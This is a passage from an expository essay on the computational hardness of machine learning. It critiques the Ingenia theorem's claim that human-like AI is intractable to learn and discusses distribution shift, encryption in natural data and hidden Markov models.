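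Showing the steps has a smaller effect on the amount of data needed. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed grows at most like d² without the steps, and at most like the smaller of d² and d·log T with them. With d = 100 and T = 1,000, d² is 10,000 and d·log T is about 1,000. Joshi and colleagues do not know whether learning without the steps actually requires more examples.

The theorem requires every example to include every step, every step to be correct, and a single halfspace to produce all the steps. People usually skip steps when they write solutions.

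### A better training distribution

In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) change only the training inputs. The labels still come from the true target, and the test distribution stays the same.

Noisy parities are a good example. Write bits and labels as 1 and −1, and suppose the label is the product of 25 hidden bits out of 50. If the bits are fair coin tosses, every single bit has correlation zero with the label. Now suppose that each bit is −1 with probability only 1/50, so that its average is 0.96. The average of y·xᵢ is then

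0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.375 if position i is in the hidden subset, and 0.96²⁶ ≈ 0.346 if it is not.

A hundred thousand examples are enough to tell the two groups apart, even if a few percent of the labels are wrong. Once we know the subset, we can predict the label for any input, including inputs whose bits are fair coin tosses. Medvedev and colleagues proved that noisy parities can be learned this way in polynomial time for every test distribution.

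They also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on this problem. When half the training examples had biased bits and half had fair ones, the network learned to predict the labels of examples with fair bits, with 0%, 2% or 5% label noise. When all the examples had fair bits, it did not learn in a million training steps. A network trained only on biased bits also failed on fair ones. A biased example contains one −1 on average, so that network hardly ever saw inputs like the fair ones it was tested on.

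All their experiments use artificial bit strings. In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found another way that a mismatch between training and test data can help. When the test data are a mixture of several sources, training on the same sources in different proportions can improve results, even if the sources are unrelated. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) connects this idea with intermediate steps by treating a mixture of examples with steps as a helpful training distribution for a task whose test examples have none.

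If the training distribution may depend on the target, it can give away the answer, for example when the frequency of each input bit encodes part of the target's description. Medvedev and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a specially built network can then learn every polynomial-size circuit, but they regard this as cheating and prefer to let the training distribution depend only on the class of targets and the test distribution.

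If the training distribution may be chosen at random, this is nearly the same as letting the learner submit a fixed list of questions in advance. Functions of a few hidden bits and decision trees of logarithmic depth are learnable this way. Michael Kharitonov proved in 1993, under a cryptographic assumption, that circuits with some fixed number of layers remain hard to learn even if the learner can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. So under that assumption, no training distribution chosen without knowledge of the target makes those circuits easy to learn.

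## What the results say about natural data and about AI, 2023 to 2026

Real data seldom meet the conditions that make learning provably easy, so it is tempting to conclude that the hardness theorems apply to them instead. Applied to people, the argument runs:

1. No efficient method learns every distribution.
2. Human behaviour is a distribution over situations and responses.
3. So no efficient method learns human behaviour.

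The conclusion does not follow, because the same argument would wrongly imply that Gaussian data are hard to learn from. If certain lattice problems are hard, every efficient learner fails on at least one input distribution to come within 10 percentage points of the best halfspace's accuracy. That distribution need not be Gaussian, and polynomial regression does come within 10 points on Gaussian inputs in polynomial time.

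Line 1 means only that every efficient method fails on some distribution. The argument also assumes that human behaviour is one of those distributions, and none of the theorems proves this.

That premise is awkward to state, because computational hardness is a property of infinite families of problems. As with Shamir's natural targets, a learner that faces only one target can succeed by always outputting the right predictor. Nobody knows the right predictor for human behaviour, but a proof that learning it is NP-hard must still specify a family of possible behaviours that the learner has to handle.

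### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) develop the argument furthest, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that using machine learning to build a system with human-like cognition is intractable, and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw error-free examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

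In the formal version, a situation is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. Write B for the set of all behaviours and B_s for those that people might show in situation s. The engineer also has a size limit K, which stands for the available computer memory. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random examples, satisfies

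Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. Both δ and ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The program only has to do slightly better than random guessing. With m = 8 there are 256 behaviours. If 4 of them are acceptable in each situation, a random guess is right 1.56% of the time. With n = 100 and ε = 1/n², the program has to be right 1.57% of the time.

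Van Rooij and colleagues also allow A to run in polynomial time, so they accept that human cognition may be fast to compute. They argue that the hard part is finding the program from examples. They call their result, that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the Ingenia theorem.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We can draw labelled examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. We also have a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

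- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k gives the right label with probability 1.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The problem is to decide which case holds.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding a program of length at most k that fits a set of examples is NP-hard under randomized reductions, so an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. Roughly, each of his examples contains pieces of a secret bit, encrypted with different random keys, and the label is the secret bit. A program that stores enough of the right keys can recover the label. The length limit k restricts how many keys the program can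 store, and finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard.

Hirahara's theorem depends on the limit k on the length of the output program. Earlier NP-hardness proofs for learning restricted the output's form instead, for example to a halfspace. A much longer program could store all the keys and predict every label in both cases, so the theorem does not show that improper learning is NP-hard, and the known obstacles to proving that from P ≠ NP remain. The Ingenia theorem has the same limitation, so neither result applies to an engineer who may use far more memory than the shortest good program needs.

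The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning has five steps:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its n-bit strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
3. Run M on examples from this instance to get a program A, then measure A's accuracy on fresh examples.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and keep the most accurate program.
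5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program of length at most k exists, so each run of M succeeds with probability at least δ. If δ is 1/100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004. If ε is also 1/100, 400,000 fresh examples per run are enough to tell 51% accuracy from 50%. In the chance case, M's output is too short to do better than chance, so the final answer is again right. M would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

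### One letter for two distributions

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to step 2. The proof assumes that a method M learns human behaviour, but this doesn't imply that M can learn the encrypted bits step 2 gives it. If it can't, step 5 gives wrong answers and there is no contradiction.

D has two meanings in the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their formal problem D can be any distribution. Guerzhoy notes that the full proof in their appendix requires M to succeed whatever D is.

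| Meaning of D | Does the reduction work? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| any distribution | yes | no efficient method learns every distribution that a short program can label |
| human behaviour | no | nothing about human behaviour |

The result in the first row holds if NP-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithms. It is not surprising, because cryptography had already provided hard distributions in the 1980s. To get a result for the second row, we would have to translate every instance of Perfect-vs-Chance into a collection of things that people do.

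Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument leads to a false conclusion about ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If we replace human-like AI with recognizing these photographs, every step of the proof stays the same, so it would follow that no efficient method can label them even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 a neural network put the right category, out of 1,000, among its first five guesses for about 85% of the test photographs.

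Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured, answering the possible objection that its distribution is nearly arbitrary because people can respond to almost anything in almost any way. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where there are 4,096 ways to choose a starting square and a destination but only 20 legal opening moves. If any legal move counts as human-like, a random guess succeeds about 0.5% of the time, while a program that has learned only the rules always succeeds.

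### Inductive bias and hard subsets

Guerzhoy makes two further points about what a repaired proof would have to overcome.

The first concerns inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learning method favours before it sees any data. Suppose inputs have three bits and a learner has seen labels for seven of the eight possible inputs. Two functions fit those labels, and they disagree on the eighth input, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all functions, no learner beats another on unseen inputs. But a suitable bias helps a great deal on a particular kind of data. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of it. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that suits human behaviour, but notes that nobody has proved it impossible to find one.

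A proof about human-like behaviour also needs a mathematical definition of it. Van Rooij and colleagues define the sets B_s abstractly and do not describe which behaviours belong to them in any actual situation. Their proof doesn't need such a description because the behaviours in step 2 are just 0 and 1.

We might try to avoid a definition by finding one hard part of human behaviour. People can follow encryption algorithms with pen and paper, so perhaps their behaviour already contains functions that no efficient method can learn. Guerzhoy's reply depends on what the data include. If they include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier, as in the theorem of Joshi and colleagues about chains of halfspaces. If they leave out the steps and the secret key, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. In a one-time pad, for example, a person adds a random secret bit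 to each bit of the message. Nobody without the pad can predict the result, however much computing power they have, so failing to predict it doesn't make a machine less human-like.

He also suggests that people may only carry out algorithms that are already written down somewhere, possibly as code in the training data. This is speculation, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown how to write code that behaves like a person in general.

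### The case for the Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the objection that AI seems to work mainly by arguing that real engineers have a harder task than Dr. Ingenia. They point out that real data contain errors and gaps, and that people expect far more from an AI than slightly beating chance. They therefore call the theorem's estimate of the difficulty a gross underestimate.

This argument fails because the theorem requires success on every distribution, while real engineers only need to succeed on the one they face. The theorem's idealizations make the task easier on any given distribution, but this requirement makes it much harder, and we have no reason to expect the first effect to outweigh the second.

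They also argue that current systems only appear human-like, because rigorous tests reveal errors that casual tests miss. They claim that an AI will always be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much it improves. They also rule out building human cognition one capacity at a time, because combining the capacities would be a fast way to do what the theorem proves impossible. These last two claims assume that the theorem covers human behaviour, so neither is evidence that it does. The evidence about errors is independent of the theorem, but it comes from particular systems, and later systems may not make the same errors.

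By December 2026, models trained largely on human writing had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had also proved that the plane needs at least six colours if points one unit apart must have different colours. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, stresses that the colouring proof took a new approach rather than a larger search. These successes make it very hard to believe that human data are among the distributions from which efficient methods learn nothing, although no finite list of results can refute a claim about what happens as n grows without limit.

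Van Rooij and colleagues concede that cognition may be a form of computation, that a human-like program exists, and that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". Guerzhoy concedes that nobody has proved that human-level AI is achievable by learning, let alone inevitable. He also thinks it is conceptually possible to attempt a reduction to the problem of learning actual human behaviour. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

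Van Rooij's *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (September 2026) explains the concepts behind her work for a general audience. If cognition is computation, she writes, then cognitive functions are among the tractable functions, which are among the computable ones. She describes polynomial time and a more lenient standard, fixed-parameter tractability, which lets the running time grow exponentially in a parameter that stays small. The same idea could apply to learning, since a problem that is hard for arbitrary distributions may be tractable for people's behaviour if some parameter of human data is small. The Ingenia theorem places no such limit on the distribution D.

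Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened, and he thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. A weakness of this argument is that Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce a behaviour specified beforehand, which evolution did not, and this can be much harder than producing some interesting behaviour.

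### Why hardness still matters in practice

According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the limits of AI or of people, because its results mostly concern exact, general methods on ever larger inputs. That description fits the NP-hardness of training three-node networks, but not Daniely's theorem about halfspaces, which rules out randomized programs that are right on even 51% of new examples, or the results for Gaussian inputs, which concern one specific distribution.

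*Complexity no Bar to AI* criticizes the argument that AI will remain weak because many problems become rapidly harder as they grow. It faults the argument for ignoring constant factors and extra computing resources, and for assuming that a small advantage in ability brings only a small reward. Hard problems are also just as hard for people, so they are no reason to expect machines to stay below the human level.

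But some hardness results have consequences that anyone can observe, such as the failure of gradient descent on parities of about 30 bits and the security of encryption. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for the present situation, in which AI and better algorithms deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remain unbroken. If hardness had no practical meaning, the codes would have been broken too.

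Natural data contain some of the hard problems themselves, because text on the internet includes encrypted messages, digital signatures and checksums. Encrypted messages usually use an alphabet of 64 characters. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program without the key can guess the next character noticeably more often than once in 64 attempts. When the decrypted text also appears, the pair is the kind of example that Kearns and Valiant used to prove that learning is hard.

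Being unable to read encrypted messages has little effect on a model's average performance. Suppose that one character in 10,000 belongs to an encrypted message. A model that gives all 64 possible characters equal probability needs 6 bits to encode each encrypted character, which adds 0.0006 bits per character to its average over the whole text. Ordinary English takes roughly one bit per character.

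Fortnow proposes a description of trained networks that fits this example. His *Machine Learning and Complexity* (Computational Complexity, 2026) treats a trained model as a probability distribution that a fast program can compute and that gives every outcome at least some minimum probability. Given an encrypted message, such a model can do no better than treat the characters as random. That is enough to imitate a person who pastes such messages into emails, because nobody without the key can tell random characters from real ones, but it is not enough to imitate a person who decrypts them. Learning to produce human-like text can thus be easy where predicting the right answer is hard, and the Ingenia theorem does not distinguish between these two tasks.

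Protein folding shows how natural instances can be easier than the general problem. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet neural networks predict the shapes of many natural proteins accurately. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* attributes their success to evolution, which selected a small, highly structured subset of chains. This success does not make the general problem easy, and a network trained on natural proteins might do badly on random chains.

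NP-hardness is therefore a reason to look for structure. Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good software now solves many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, and he calls NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches". For training problems, the hardness proofs often suggest which approach to try, such as adding products of inputs as features or using a few more hidden units.

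### What a theorem about natural data would need

There is no accepted mathematical definition of natural data, so no theorem shows that learning from it is easy or hard. A hardness result would need a formal model of the data, evidence that real data fit the model, and a reduction whose data sets all belong to the model. The Ingenia theorem lacks all three for human behaviour.

Hidden Markov models come closer to natural data. They generate a sequence by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a symbol at each step. Engineers used them for decades to recognize speech, and biologists use them to analyse DNA. In 2005 Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed that learning these models from examples is, in general, at least as hard as learning parities from noisy labels.

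A hidden Markov model can emit random bits one at a time while its hidden state records whether the number of ones so far within a secret subset of positions is odd. At the end it emits that answer, with a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The state only needs to hold the position, the latest bit and the running answer, so about 120 states are enough for 30 bits. Every sequence in the proof comes from such a model, so the reduction stays within the class of hidden Markov models.

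Evidence that real data resemble these hard cases is lacking. In ordinary speech, nearby sounds help to predict one another, whereas in this construction, if all 30 positions are in the subset, knowing 29 of the 30 bits does not help to predict the final answer. Mossel and Roch also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for models whose transition matrices are invertible and not too close to singular. To apply the hardness result to speech, someone would have to show that the models that fit speech violate this condition in a way that hides something like a parity.

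Real data easily fit a broad class of distributions, but they may look nothing like the hardest distributions in it. Such a theorem would be more informative for a narrower class, but harder to prove, because the reduction has less room to encode a hard problem. Testing whether real data belong to the class is also difficult, as it is for the Gaussian.

Another approach is to ask which individual distributions are learnable. Hirahara and Nanashima characterize, without any unproved assumption, the distributions over sequences for which an efficient program can predict later symbols from earlier ones. Their characterization uses prequential compression, in which a program predicts each symbol from those before it and uses fewer bits for symbols to which it gave higher probability. A symbol predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one predicted with probability 1/64 takes six.

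Compression also gives an upper bound on how unpredictable text is. If a model compresses new text to one bit per character, the text is at least that predictable, whatever its true distribution. If no known model does better, the remaining bit may be true randomness, a pattern that no efficient program can find, or a pattern that nobody has found yet. The compression rate alone is not enough to determine which.
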